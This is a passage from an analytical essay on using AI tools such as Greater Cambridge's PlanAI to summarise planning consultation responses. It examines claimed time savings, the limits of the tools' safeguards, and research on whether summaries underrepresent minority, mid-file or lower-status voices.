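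Counts can be unhelpful too. The Cambridge Biomedical Campus, a hospital and research site, drew 405 comments from 67 respondents, and the planners classed 381 of the comments as neither for nor against. A councillor could learn what those respondents wanted only from a written account. Counts can also be wrong. The same statement attributes 8,415 comments to 8,415 individuals and organisations. This is apparently a slip, since Cambridge City Council's *Updated Greater Cambridge Local Plan published ahead of final public consultation* (2026) gives the number of respondents as just over 1,280.

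### How PlanAI works

PlanAI also comes from Greater Cambridge. Researchers at the University of Liverpool built it with the local planners. Three of the researchers and two of the planners explain it in a question-and-answer piece, *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* (Green, Lord and colleagues). The tool works in five steps.

1. It removes personal information from the submissions.
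2. A language model writes a short summary of each submission.
3. A second model compares the summary with the submission. If they diverge, the tool revises the summary and checks it again, and it saves the summary only when the two models agree.
4. The tool writes an overall report, with a summary of the main issues and a longer list of points for and against. Each point cites the submissions it came from.
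5. It analyses where the submissions came from, including how the number varies with the deprivation of the area.

It isn't entirely clear how the first step works. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Planning Policy Privacy Notice* tells residents that the tool will use any personal data in a submission when summarising it. Both statements could be true if the tool does the redacting itself. But if it redacts too strictly, it could remove the mention of the father's wheelchair from the woman's letter about parking, which is also a risk with PAS's advice on chatbots.

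For the fifth step, the planners share full postcodes with the university, according to Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Privacy statement*. The resulting map can show officers that a whole estate has sent in nothing, so they can visit it before the next round. The deprivation figures need more care because they describe areas, and a wealthy person living in a poor neighbourhood is counted as a submission from a poor neighbourhood.

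Official accounts differ on what kind of model this is. The ministry's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) calls it a "bespoke" language model trained on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data. The councils' *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* (Greater Cambridge Shared Planning) also describes training it on more than 100,000 submissions. But its makers say they adapted an existing OpenAI model. They ran their code on 100,385 old submissions, compared the results with the summaries officers had published at the time, and refined the tool.

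The makers are presumably right, and they describe something closer to testing than to training, which would change the model itself. Other councils, such as Hull's, should find a tool built on a general model easier to adopt than one trained mainly on data from Cambridge, but the tool's summaries may change whenever the makers switch to a newer OpenAI model.

### What sixteen minutes saves

In January 2025 the planners tested PlanAI on three live consultations about guidance documents on the Biomedical Campus, developers' obligations and health impact assessments. Officers summarised the 320 submissions as usual, and PlanAI summarised the same ones. The officers took 18.5 hours, or about three and a half minutes per submission. PlanAI took 16 minutes, or three seconds per submission, including the time it spent writing overall reports, which the officers didn't have to write.

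Summarising was only part of the job, though. Green and colleagues put the officers' total at 65 hours, including processing the submissions and responding to them, so the summaries took about 28% of the time. (Lord (2025), in *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*, gives just over 60 hours, which would make it about 31%.) The saving therefore depends on what it is a percentage of, and on how long officers spend checking the tool's work:

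| | By hand | With PlanAI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the summaries | 18.5 hours | 16 minutes | 99% |
| All the work on the 320 submissions | 65 hours | 46.8 hours | 28% |
| The same, if an officer checks each summary for one minute | 65 hours | 52.1 hours | 20% |
| The same, with two minutes each | 65 hours | 57.4 hours | 12% |

The last two rows are hypothetical, but some checking is necessary. The privacy notice promises that officers will review every summary the tool writes, whereas Green and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample. Officers are also supposed to keep reading every submission, so if the 18.5 hours included reading as well as writing, they will still need some of that time.

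The Local Government Association's case study, *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*, reports the result as a saving of "over 60%", which matches neither the saving on summaries alone nor the saving on the whole job. It also states that a local plan consultation typically brings in about 9,500 comments, which can take up to 450 officer days to process. It says PlanAI should do "the same task" in under an hour for £1 to £3, but PlanAI can't do all of that work because it doesn't decide how the plan should change. If summarising takes the same share of the time as in the test, it accounts for about 128 of the 450 days. Saving even half of those days would still be well worth £3.

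### Savings in other councils

The ministry then paid £45,000 to try PlanAI in five more authorities: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG reports efficiency gains of around 90%, based on the authorities' figures for how long earlier consultations took to summarise by hand. This is a weaker comparison than the one in Cambridge, where people and the tool worked on the same submissions.

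The 90% saving also excludes preparation time. Some of the authorities needed two to three weeks to redact the submissions, format the data and rerun the tool until the results were usable. If a council would need ten weeks to summarise its comments by hand, PlanAI would cut that to one, and three weeks of preparation would bring the total to four. If the council would need only four weeks by hand, the total with PlanAI would be nearly three and a half. These examples somewhat understate the time PlanAI saves, because a council has to redact comments before publishing them anyway, and a second attempt should go faster.

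In Greenwich, PlanAI attached some comments to the wrong policies, partly because the policies overlapped. This can do more harm than clumsy wording because a comment may reach the wrong officer. If different officers handle housing and transport, a comment about lorries tagged as housing goes to someone who can do little about it. The ministry advises councils to name their policies clearly and structure the document well. This should help, but residents will still write about their street rather than about a policy.

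Some of the reports also didn't show how many people had raised each point until the tool's settings were changed. Without those counts, a complaint from 300 people looks the same as a complaint from one. This may not matter to an officer who is weighing arguments, but it matters to a councillor who takes a list of ten bullet points to mean ten widely held opinions.

The ministry calls PlanAI's output an "impartial account" that does not weight views. The tool makes no recommendations, but a report that puts traffic in its first paragraph and wheelchair access on page six gives traffic more weight, even if nobody intended that. Lord argues that planning officers also weight views unevenly, because they probably remember the submissions they read last better than those they read first. A model may well be more consistent. An easy test would be to give PlanAI the same submissions in a different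 order and see whether the main issues change.

In an older pilot, West Oxfordshire and Cotswold councils used £280,000 of government money to add OpenAI's model to two consultation websites they already had, Konveio and Go Vocal. The new features tagged comments by keyword, reduced long comments to bullet points and summarised groups of comments that shared a tag or a chapter. Local Digital's *Exploring how Artificial Intelligence (AI) can reduce the time taken to summarise* reports a saving of up to 85% in officer time.

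That figure compares a 2023 consultation in West Oxfordshire with a 2022 one in Cotswold. The councils, residents and officers were all different, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the tools, and Local Digital reports no check on the quality of the summaries. The Cambridge test is much better in both its comparison and its check on quality. In the older pilot, officers also had to process emails and letters by hand, whereas PlanAI summarises them.

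### Who judged the summaries

Green and colleagues write that Greater Cambridge Shared Planning made an "independent comparison" of the officers' summaries and PlanAI's and found no noticeable difference in quality. The planning service was independent of the university, but it had commissioned the tool and helped to develop it. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) attributes the finding to "the project team", which is more accurate. The comparison was qualitative, with no published count of the points each summary missed. Where the summaries differed, the reviewers thought the differences trivial, or found that PlanAI had included something the officers had left out.

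*The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, by Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, includes five pairs of summaries, which are more informative than the verdict. In the simplest pair, a resident wants a bridge over a ditch so that cyclists and pedestrians can reach a cycleway. Either summary would get the request to the right person, though the officer's keeps the tone of a letter ("Please can a bridge be placed over the ditch") and PlanAI's is more formal ("requests the construction of a bridge").

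In another pair, PlanAI's summary is better. The officer's single sentence credits the guidance with filling a gap left when the campus did not update its masterplan. PlanAI's summary also includes a detail an officer would want to know, that the comment's writer had sat on a local liaison group that unsuccessfully urged the campus company to prepare such a framework. But it is almost three times as long as the officer's, and a longer summary generally misses less but saves its reader less time.

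The fourth pair is the worrying one because each summary leaves out the other's points. According to the officer's summary, the guidance is "extremely thin" on improving the existing hospital, and the planners should do more than "cut and paste" national policy. PlanAI's summary goes through five other paragraphs of the guidance in detail, covering points from unsupported claims about the hospital to the source of an infographic.

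Each of them may have missed most of a long letter, or the officer may have split the letter into several comments and been summarising only one. The published sample doesn't include the letters, so readers can't tell which. If PlanAI was given the whole letter, it left out a complaint about the planners' own work, and the planners then chose that summary to show the standard of the tool's work.

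In a better test, someone who had seen neither summary would list the points in each of, say, 50 submissions, and a second person would mark which of those points each summary contained. The summaries would need some editing to hide their source, because all five of PlanAI's begin with the words "The representation".

### Can the design rule out mistakes?

Green and colleagues say that PlanAI can't make up submissions, miss key points or give misleading summaries: "The tool has been designed so this is not possible." Their reasons are that the tool draws only on submissions in its database, the second model checks each summary, and the overall report cites its sources. These safeguards make mistakes less likely, but they can't rule them out.

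The database limits what the model receives, but the model's wording also depends on the large amount of other text it was trained on. For example, the first of the five published summaries expands "SPD" as "Spatial Planning Document", when the term is "supplementary planning document". The resident may have made that mistake, but more likely the model filled in a plausible phrase. The error is minor but surprising, because the Local Government Association describes the tool as trained on 40,000 planning terms and acronyms.

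The second model should catch many errors. If the first model dropped a point from five submissions in every hundred, and the second caught four of those five omissions, one submission in a hundred would still lose a point, or about 84 in a consultation with 8,415 comments. These rates are invented, but the makers' statement would be true only if the checker caught every omission. A checker of the same kind as the first model may also classify the same points as too minor to mention, in which case the tool will save the summary without them. The makers describe this check only for summaries of single submissions, but the overall report needs it more because it condenses thousands of points into a few pages.

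Citations are a good way to catch invented points in a report. An officer who doubts that anyone asked for a swimming pool can follow the citation and check. Citations don't help her find omissions, because a point missing from the report has no citation. To find those, she would have to start from the submissions and check whether each one's points reached the report. This is worth doing for at least a sample of submissions, since a missed argument could make the consultation unlawful, as The Consultation Institute warns.

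The ministry's own advice is more modest. It tells councils to treat PlanAI's output as "a very good first draft".

### When the tool removes things on purpose

Green and colleagues write that PlanAI also filters out harmful content, such as discriminatory language, swearing, violent comments and any mention of self-harm, so that it isn't considered in the tool's outputs. They don't specify whether the filter removes only the sentence containing such content or the whole submission.

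A council has good reasons to keep abuse out of a published report. Plans for Gypsy and Traveller sites can attract racist letters. But a filter that detects offensive words may not distinguish a letter that insults Travellers from one in which a Traveller quotes insults that neighbours have shouted at her. If the filter removes her letter, the council loses evidence about where a site would be safe.

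Self-harm is even harder to handle. A woman might write that she has lived in one room with two children for three years, that some nights she no longer wants to be alive, and that the plan should require more council homes near the school. If the filter removes one sentence, her summary reads as a polite request for council homes. If it removes everything, the council also loses a planning argument that it has a duty to consider. In both cases, the version that officers use omits the most urgent part of her letter.

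The planners have promised to read every submission, but with 8,415 comments, it could be weeks before anyone reaches her letter. It would be much safer if the filter sent such a letter to a named member of staff the same day, so that someone could contact her and offer help. The staff member could also write the summary, leaving out the private detail but recording that overcrowding has seriously harmed her health.

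The same words can also appear in a calm policy argument. In the recent Cambridge consultation, the county council's public health team asked the planners to cover gambling in their policy on healthy new developments because, it said, gambling causes debt, crime and mental health crises, including suicide. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Draft Greater Cambridge Local Plan for consultation* includes all of this in its published summary, but doesn't state whether PlanAI or a person wrote it, so the summary doesn't show how the filter would treat such a comment. PlanAI's makers could easily run the comment through the tool and publish the result.

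### Letting residents correct their own summary

Residents are best placed to notice when a summary leaves out a point they made. Greater Cambridge already emailed people the officers' summaries of their submissions, and they could ask for changes. People in two focus groups wanted the same chance to check AI summaries (Green, Lord and colleagues, in *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*). The university and the company behind the consultation website have since built a tool that uses a model to summarise a resident's comment immediately and lets her amend the summary before she submits it. The planners used this tool in the local plan consultation.

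Asking residents to check their own summaries is probably PlanAI's best safeguard, because it can expose omissions, which citations cannot. Residents also check while they still remember what they meant. But some people will approve a summary that is only roughly right, as in the American chatbot survey, and confident people are more likely to make corrections. A developer's planning agent will go through every clause, while someone who struggles with written English may be relieved that the text looks official and approve it.

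The instant summary also doesn't reach people who don't use the website. In the local plan consultation, 80% of comments came through the web, 19% by email and 1% on paper. The people who sent the nearly 1,700 emailed and paper comments had no chance to correct a summary before submitting. They should at least get the later email, or a letter if they wrote on paper.

A larger problem is that the overall report can still misrepresent residents after they have all approved their own summaries. It could reduce what the 60 disabled residents on the invented shopping street wrote to "some concerns about parking", and they would have no button for correcting that. Dembrane, a tool that records and analyses group discussions, comes closer to allowing such corrections. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), it can produce its analysis while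 the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge its account of the whole conversation. A council can't gather 1,280 respondents in a hall, but it could publish a draft of the overall report and give them two weeks to point out what is missing.

In its account of the feature, the ministry doesn't say how many respondents changed their summaries. Greater Cambridge should publish that number and the changes, which would show what respondents think PlanAI tends to miss. Lord also sees the instant summary as a chance to verify that the person submitting is human. The summary alone won't do that, because a program that can write an objection can also approve a summary of it.

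Residents can also opt out of having PlanAI summarise their comments, either by choosing an option on the website or by stating clearly in a letter or email that they don't want AI used. About 5% of respondents opted out in the local plan consultation, which would be roughly 64 people, and officers dealt with their comments by hand. The planning teams thought this struck the right balance, and it adds little work for officers.

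The 5% is a poor measure of distrust, however, because it leaves out anyone who sent a letter without knowing about the rule and anyone who did not comment at all because AI was mentioned. If PlanAI writes the overall report from the submissions it has processed, an officer has to add the points from the other 5%, or the report councillors read will leave out the people who refused the tool.

### Asking the comments a question

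Some tools answer an analyst's questions about the comments with short summaries instead of writing a fixed report. They use retrieval, the technique that lets a chatbot look up passages in council policies. *Analyzing Data from Urban Citizen Participation by applying the Retrieval Augmented Generation*, by Borchers, Milutzki and colleagues, describes a prototype built on GPT-4. The analyst uploads a spreadsheet of comments and types a request, and the prototype instructs the model to cite the file and lines its answer is based on.

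Citing the lines behind an answer works for a narrow question, such as whether anyone mentioned the library crossing. The researchers admit that it works less well for a summary, which may draw on hundreds of lines. Ten of the twelve specialists they interviewed beforehand had wanted clear sources.

The researchers then paid 42 people, recruited online, to try the prototype for 15 minutes on comments from a real city. These testers rated their own knowledge of urban planning at 3.9 out of 6 on average. They gave the tool 4.9 out of 6 for saving time and 4.6 for their trust in its accuracy. These ratings are first impressions, since nobody measured the time saved or checked the answers. Of the testers, 57% never asked where an answer had come from.

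With a tool like this, the officer decides what to look for, which helps if she knows the street. She can ask whether anyone needs to park within 40 metres of the chemist, which no standard report would answer. If she asks only for the main concerns about parking, she may get only the shopkeepers' concerns.

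## Whose views a summary keeps

A shopkeeper who read a summary containing only the shopkeepers' concerns would find nothing wrong with it, while a disabled resident would notice at once that hers was missing. A summary is representative if the people who commented can find their own views in it. That could mean three different things, and a summary can do well on one and badly on another:

- **Recognition:** each person who commented finds her own view in the summary.
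- **Proportion:** each view gets space according to how many people hold it.
- **Weight:** the summary includes every point that could change the decision, however few people made it.

Suppose the council summarises the 1,000 submissions about the invented shopping street in 1,000 words. If it allotted words in strict proportion to submissions, supporters would get 600, opponents 340 and the disabled residents 60. Sixty words are enough to explain the problem, so those residents would probably recognise their view. But a single letter would get one word, which is too few to explain, for example, that the new trees would stand where fire engines need to turn.

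### The DeliberationBank study

Researchers have mostly tested recognition, because they can simply ask people about it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so on a large scale in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. They collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, none of which concerned planning. Five were for-or-against questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

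Five language models wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each of them wrote an opinion on the question, compared the summary with another one, and rated it from 1 to 5 on four scales:

| Scale | What the rater judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective |
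| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives |
| Neutrality | Whether it is balanced |
| Policy approval | Whether policymakers should use it to make decisions |

The raters had not written any of the opinions in the batch. If a rater couldn't find her view in a summary, the model might have dropped it, or the batch might not have included it. A council would need to ask the people whose comments went into the summary whether it kept their views.

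Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the human ratings so that they could score many more summaries than people could read. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. General-purpose models rated the same summaries less accurately, with correlations no higher than 0.4 on any scale. Even the trained model's scores are rough, so they are more useful for comparing averages than for deciding whether a summary kept one resident's view.

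The trained judge scored summaries by 18 models: three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini), Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok-4, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. On a scale of 0 to 1, average scores across the four scales ranged only from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Summaries improved as the batch grew from 10 opinions to about 100, but not beyond that.

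### How much worse minority views fared

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and treated those who said yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well. On the judge's scale, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's, so these gaps are about two thirds and one sixth of a point.

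People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so for all ten questions the researchers also used a program to pick out opinions that were unlike the rest. These opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the others, or 0.3 of a point. Groups of the same size picked at random scored only 0.001 lower. The paper emphasizes that the first gap is 34 times the second, but even a small gap would be many times larger than one so close to zero.

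The gap is probably real but modest, and the summaries still included the minority views. It is based on the trained judge's scores, because nobody asked the minority participants what they thought of the summaries. A gap is also not always unfair, since a summary that gave each view space in exact proportion to its support would probably get lower marks from people in the minority.

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published the same test on current models, which may well do better. But the gap on the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model tested, so a council that buys a better model may not close it.

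A council might also have one model choose the better of two summaries. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested this by showing each of four models 1,200 pairs twice, swapping the order the second time. When they had to choose, the models picked the summary in the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

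### An official summary in Canada

Canada's government used several language models to classify the responses to a consultation on its national AI strategy. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and used them to draft the official report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the report's summaries, each six sentences long, with 5,253 responses on the same subjects. A program measured how close each response was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the summary.

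As a baseline, Mahajan drew six responses at random 2,000 times and treated each set as a summary. The random responses came closer than the official summary to what people had written. On education and skills, they scored 0.565 on average, against 0.514 for the official summary, and on trust in AI, 0.579 against 0.533.

Real responses have an advantage in this comparison because they are written like other responses. The measure also can't distinguish leaving a view out from putting it in more general terms. In Mahajan's example, "AI will destroy the teaching profession" becomes "concerns about job displacement". Mahajan doesn't count this as exclusion, but a teacher might.

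The paper reports that the summaries "effectively excluded" 16.9% and 15.3% of participants. It counts a response as excluded if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below this cutoff, so these totals are not very informative. The breakdown by topic is more useful. Of the 193 responses that expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, 88% fell below the cutoff, compared with none of the 335 about workforce skills.

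Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly lost dissent, which fits most of the groups but not all. Fewer than 1% of the 304 responses sceptical of AI in education fell below the cutoff, compared with half of the 251 that called for transparency and regulation.

The shortest fifth of responses also scored almost 0.04 lower than the rest after adjustment for other features of the writing. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the official summaries and the random responses. If the same holds in planning, a chatbot that asks a resident what she means by "parking" may improve her chances of being represented in the summary.

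Because people and models both worked on the Canadian report, the audit can't show whether people or models left out the missing views. Anyone limited to six sentences would also have had to omit a great deal.

### The order of the submissions

A language model that reads hundreds of submissions at once may draw more on those at the beginning and end than on those in the middle. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested this on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Five models summarised each debate. Another model then read only the summary and wrote down what each speaker had argued, and a program scored how closely this matched the actual speech. If the summary had left a speaker out, the score was close to zero.

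The researchers also tried working in stages. The model summarised each speech separately, then drew together all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in four thematic summaries, and combined those at the end. Their published regression gives these expected scores, on a scale where higher means more faithful:

| | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
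| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, speakers lost more than half of their score when they spoke in the middle. With GPT-5, scores varied much less with speaking order. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, omitted many of the middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order. Having them work in stages reduced the effect, partly by lowering the score of whoever spoke first.

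PlanAI also summarises each submission separately before it writes an overall report, but the method that worked included thematic summaries too. When the researchers left these out and combined all the short summaries at once, the Claude models showed no clear improvement, and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers even more than before. PlanAI's makers should therefore test the step from short summaries to the overall report.

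Using DeliberationBank, Zhu and colleagues found no consistent pattern of sensitivity to order when GPT-5-mini and a mid-sized Qwen3 model summarised 500 or 1,000 opinions. They report this in an appendix, but they list sensitivity to order among their findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites them for that claim.

The two results may be compatible. In DeliberationBank many people held similar opinions, so a model that missed one in the middle could find the same view elsewhere. In the parliamentary test a summary had to attribute the right arguments to each speaker. If this explanation is right, a complaint that 200 residents make will reach the summary whatever the order of the submissions, but whether the letter about the fire engine is included could depend on its position in the file.

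A council's file of responses is rarely in random order. It may list web comments first, then emails, then paper letters, or sort everything by neighbourhood. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier work in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour whichever group came first. Residents who write on paper could similarly be underrepresented in a summary if the file lists their letters last.

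### Who wrote the comment, and how

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested whether a model treats the same comment differently depending on who seems to have written it. They took 182 real comments on American environmental rules, removed signs of who had written them, and added an invented name and occupation. They used sixteen names that suggested different races and genders, and paired each with two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor. Eight models summarised the resulting comments, and the whole study produced more than 106,000 summaries.

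Gender made no difference. The effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names. Occupation had a small effect across all the models. The street vendor's summaries were about 1% less similar in meaning to the original, about 3% more positive in tone, and 0.7 of a school grade simpler. The simpler language may do no harm, but an officer could underestimate a complaint if its summary sounds more positive.

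The researchers also added spelling and grammar mistakes to the weaker comments. This had almost no effect on how faithful the summaries were, but comments with clearer and better-supported arguments did get more faithful summaries. These results are mostly good news for residents who struggle with written English but can make their point clearly. The occupation gap seemed to widen for the weaker comments, but the researchers treat that finding as unconfirmed.

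A similarity score can't show whether a summary makes someone sound foolish. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of summaries of life-story interviews, psychologists judged whether each summary made the interviewee seem competent and whether it used stereotypes. A council could ask a few readers the same questions about its own summaries.

Removing occupations from the comments before the model reads them would prevent this bias, but a street vendor's job may be the reason her comment matters. If she writes "I sell fruit from a stall outside the bank," the officer learns where the new benches on the shopping street can't go.

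In the parliamentary test, the Claude models represented speakers of other languages less faithfully than English speakers, even when working from official English translations. The translations themselves may have caused some of the loss. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the summaries represented left-of-centre parties more faithfully, mainly because they omitted less of what those parties said. Summaries of a consultation on rent control or a bus lane could have a similar problem, though nobody has shown this for planning.

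The theme labels Consult assigned to disabled people's responses needed about as much correction as those for other people's responses, but a written summary can still leave out responses that were labelled accurately.

### How large a group must be to count

Justified representation, a rule from voting theory, is a more exact way to decide who deserves a place in a short list. Theorists developed it for electing committees. When the rule is applied to a summary, the candidates are the points it could include, and people approve or reject each one.

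If *n* people take part and the summary has room for *k* points, the rule applies to every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same point. At least one person in each such group must approve at least one point in the summary.

With 1,000 people and five points, the threshold is 200. If 200 people all want to keep the bus stop, the summary must include a point that at least one of them approves. The 60 disabled residents are too few for this guarantee to apply to them. It would apply only if at least 140 other people also approved of keeping the disabled parking, or if the summary grew to 17 points, which would lower the threshold to just under 59 (1,000 ÷ 17).

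With 20 points the threshold falls to 50, so the 60 have a claim, but a weak one. For a group of exactly 50, the rule is met if one member approves any included point. A group of 60 needs 11 such members, because the remaining 49 are too few to make a claim. Those 11 need not have approved a point about parking. If they like the new benches and the summary mentions them, it satisfies the rule even if it leaves out where disabled people will park.

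A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns every participant to one of the chosen points and keeps the groups about equal in size. With five points and 1,000 people, each point can represent only 200 of them, however popular it is, so one widely liked point cannot satisfy the rule almost alone. In an earlier study of choosing eight comments, one or two were typically enough to satisfy the basic rule, so the other places could go to any comments.

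### Choosing comments by algorithm

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared algorithms for choosing a few comments to represent all of them. The algorithms reproduce the chosen comments word for word instead of writing a summary. The data came from online discussions about protests, in which between 105 and 307 Americans answered each of six questions and voted on a few of one another's answers. A model predicted the votes they didn't cast.

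One algorithm chose the comments with the most approvals. Another, called bridging, scored each comment by its approval in the political group that liked it least, then chose the highest scorers. A third covered as wide a range of views as possible. Others followed the basic and balanced rules of justified representation, and the researchers added their own version of the balanced rule that also avoids near-duplicates. Their main measure was the share of people who approved none of the chosen comments.

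Choosing the comments with the most approvals left about as many people, or more, without a comment they approved of as choosing at random did. This is probably because popular comments often appeal to the same people. On the shopping street, for example, the three most approved comments might all praise the trees. Bridging did better, but usually not as well as the rules based on justified representation, and it requires information about people's politics. The researchers' own version generally represented the most people when there was room for only two or three comments.

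No algorithm did best on every measure, and when there were more comments to choose, covering a wide range of views sometimes worked better than the basic and balanced rules. On four of the six questions, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered, because five random comments left fewer than 5% of people without one they approved of. Hafid and colleagues found a similar pattern in British data, but those data came from groups of five people, which have too few opinions to need an algorithm. They also asked a version of ChatGPT to choose comments, and it sometimes returned fewer than requested.

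A council could print a few comments chosen this way beside its summary, so that councillors read some residents' own words. But choosing them requires votes, which a written consultation doesn't collect. The council could ask people to approve or reject a handful of other comments after sending their own, as discussion platforms do. This would take residents more effort and give campaigns another way to organise.

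### One sound objection

Every rule in this comparison starts from how many people support a view, but planning decisions often do not. Planning officers in England are meant to weigh arguments, so one objection that identifies a real danger can matter more than hundreds that repeat a general dislike of the scheme. Similarly, Kim and colleagues note that in American federal rule-making the quality of arguments counts, not the volume of submissions, and that courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignores significant comments.

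A summary can therefore do well on recognition and proportion and still leave out something the officer needs to know. If 999 out of 1,000 people found their views in it, it would score very well in a test like DeliberationBank, even if the missing view was the one about the fire engine. Justified representation wouldn't guarantee that view a place unless the summary had room for 1,000 points.

Most rare points don't merit a place in a summary. One resident may object, for example, that the trees will attract ghosts. Someone has to judge which points are relevant to planning and would matter if true, and then check whether they are true. A model could suggest candidates, but none of these studies tested whether it can recognise a decisive fact about a site.

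### What might help

The simplest remedy is a separate section for minority views. It gives the 60 disabled residents' points their own space and adds very little work. However, a councillor may read "minority views" as "views you can ignore", so a heading such as "Points that could change the scheme" would be better, with the number of people who raised each one. Telling a model to include this section may also fail to recover points the model missed, just as telling models to treat all speakers equally failed in the parliamentary test.

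*REFER* (2025) takes a different approach, which tries to give each opinion space in proportion to how often it occurs. One model counts the occurrences of each opinion, another compares the summary with those counts, and a third corrects the summary. This could stop a summary from giving the 60 residents half a sentence, but it might also cut a paragraph about the fire engine because only one person had mentioned it.

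Citations let an officer check the points in a report. They also let a simple program list the submissions that the report never cites, and she can read those first. The list won't catch every omission, because a report may cite a letter for its remark about benches and leave out its remark about the fire engine.

Shuffling the submissions and running the model several times should help recover points that it omits because of their place in the file. Suppose a point has a 30% chance of appearing in any one summary. Over five independent runs, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. This gain depends on keeping every point that appears in any run. Keeping only those that appear in most runs, as the transport ministry's CAT tool does with themes, would cut the chance to 16%, which is lower than for a single run. Shuffling also does little for a point that the model usually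 omits as too minor, wherever it is in the file. If its chance is 2% per run, five runs raise it only to about 10%.

Before relying on any of these remedies, a council could test it on a copy of the submissions from a past consultation. An officer would add a short, plain letter of objection containing one decisive fact, then have the tool summarise the submissions 20 times with the letter in a different place each time. If the fact appeared in only eight of the summaries, the officer would still have to look for such letters herself.

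## Supporting deliberation among residents

If the officer finds the letter about the fire engine, she may be the only person who learns of the problem. The 600 people who wrote in favour of the new street can't reconsider, because nobody has shown them the letter. In a discussion, its writer could have raised the point, and someone else might have suggested planting the trees further along. Deliberation adds this exchange of reasons and lets people change their minds before anyone counts their opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews research on organised discussions and reports that participants tend to learn more about the subject and become more willing to accept a result they didn't want.

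A discussion can end in agreement, common ground or compromise. People agree when they want the same thing, such as a wider pavement outside the school. They have common ground when they share part of a view but disagree about the rest. For instance, shopkeepers and disabled residents both want cars to be able to stop near the shops, but disagree about which drivers should get the spaces. In a compromise, each side accepts something it didn't want, as when a street gets half the proposed trees and keeps half its parking. If a report records that compromise as agreement, councillors won't see what each side gave up, and may think nobody would much mind losing the rest of the parking.

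### Voting on one another's statements

Polis is an open-source program that lets thousands of people respond to each other's statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present it as a way to extend deliberation to large numbers of people. Participants read short statements by others, one at a time, and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, but nobody can reply. As Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, puts it, "There is no dunk button" (Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*), so people have a reason to write statements that others can accept.

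Polis arranges the votes in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It compares the rows and groups people who vote alike. Most of the grid is empty because few people see every statement, but The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says on its page *Sparse Matrix* that the software can still find patterns.

Polis then looks for statements that all the groups support. Its score is roughly the share of each group that agrees, multiplied together. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the shopping street and fall into a group of 800 and a group of 200:

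| Statement | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars at weekends | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Widen the pavement outside the school | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The weekend closure would come first in an ordinary vote, but Polis puts the pavement first because support from one large group isn't enough to rank a statement at the top.

This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements. The 60 disabled residents may disagree with one another about trees, buses and benches, and then the software will spread them across both groups. Suppose 50 are in the large group and 10 in the small one, and everyone except these 60 agrees to remove all the parking. Agreement is then about 94% in one group and 95% in the other, which gives a score of 0.89, so the statement that would harm these residents most would rank as the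 strongest point of consensus.

Polis's grouping and scoring use ordinary statistics and worked for years without language models. The language models sort the statements by subject, name the subjects, and describe in prose where the groups agree and disagree.

### A 25-year plan for Bowling Green

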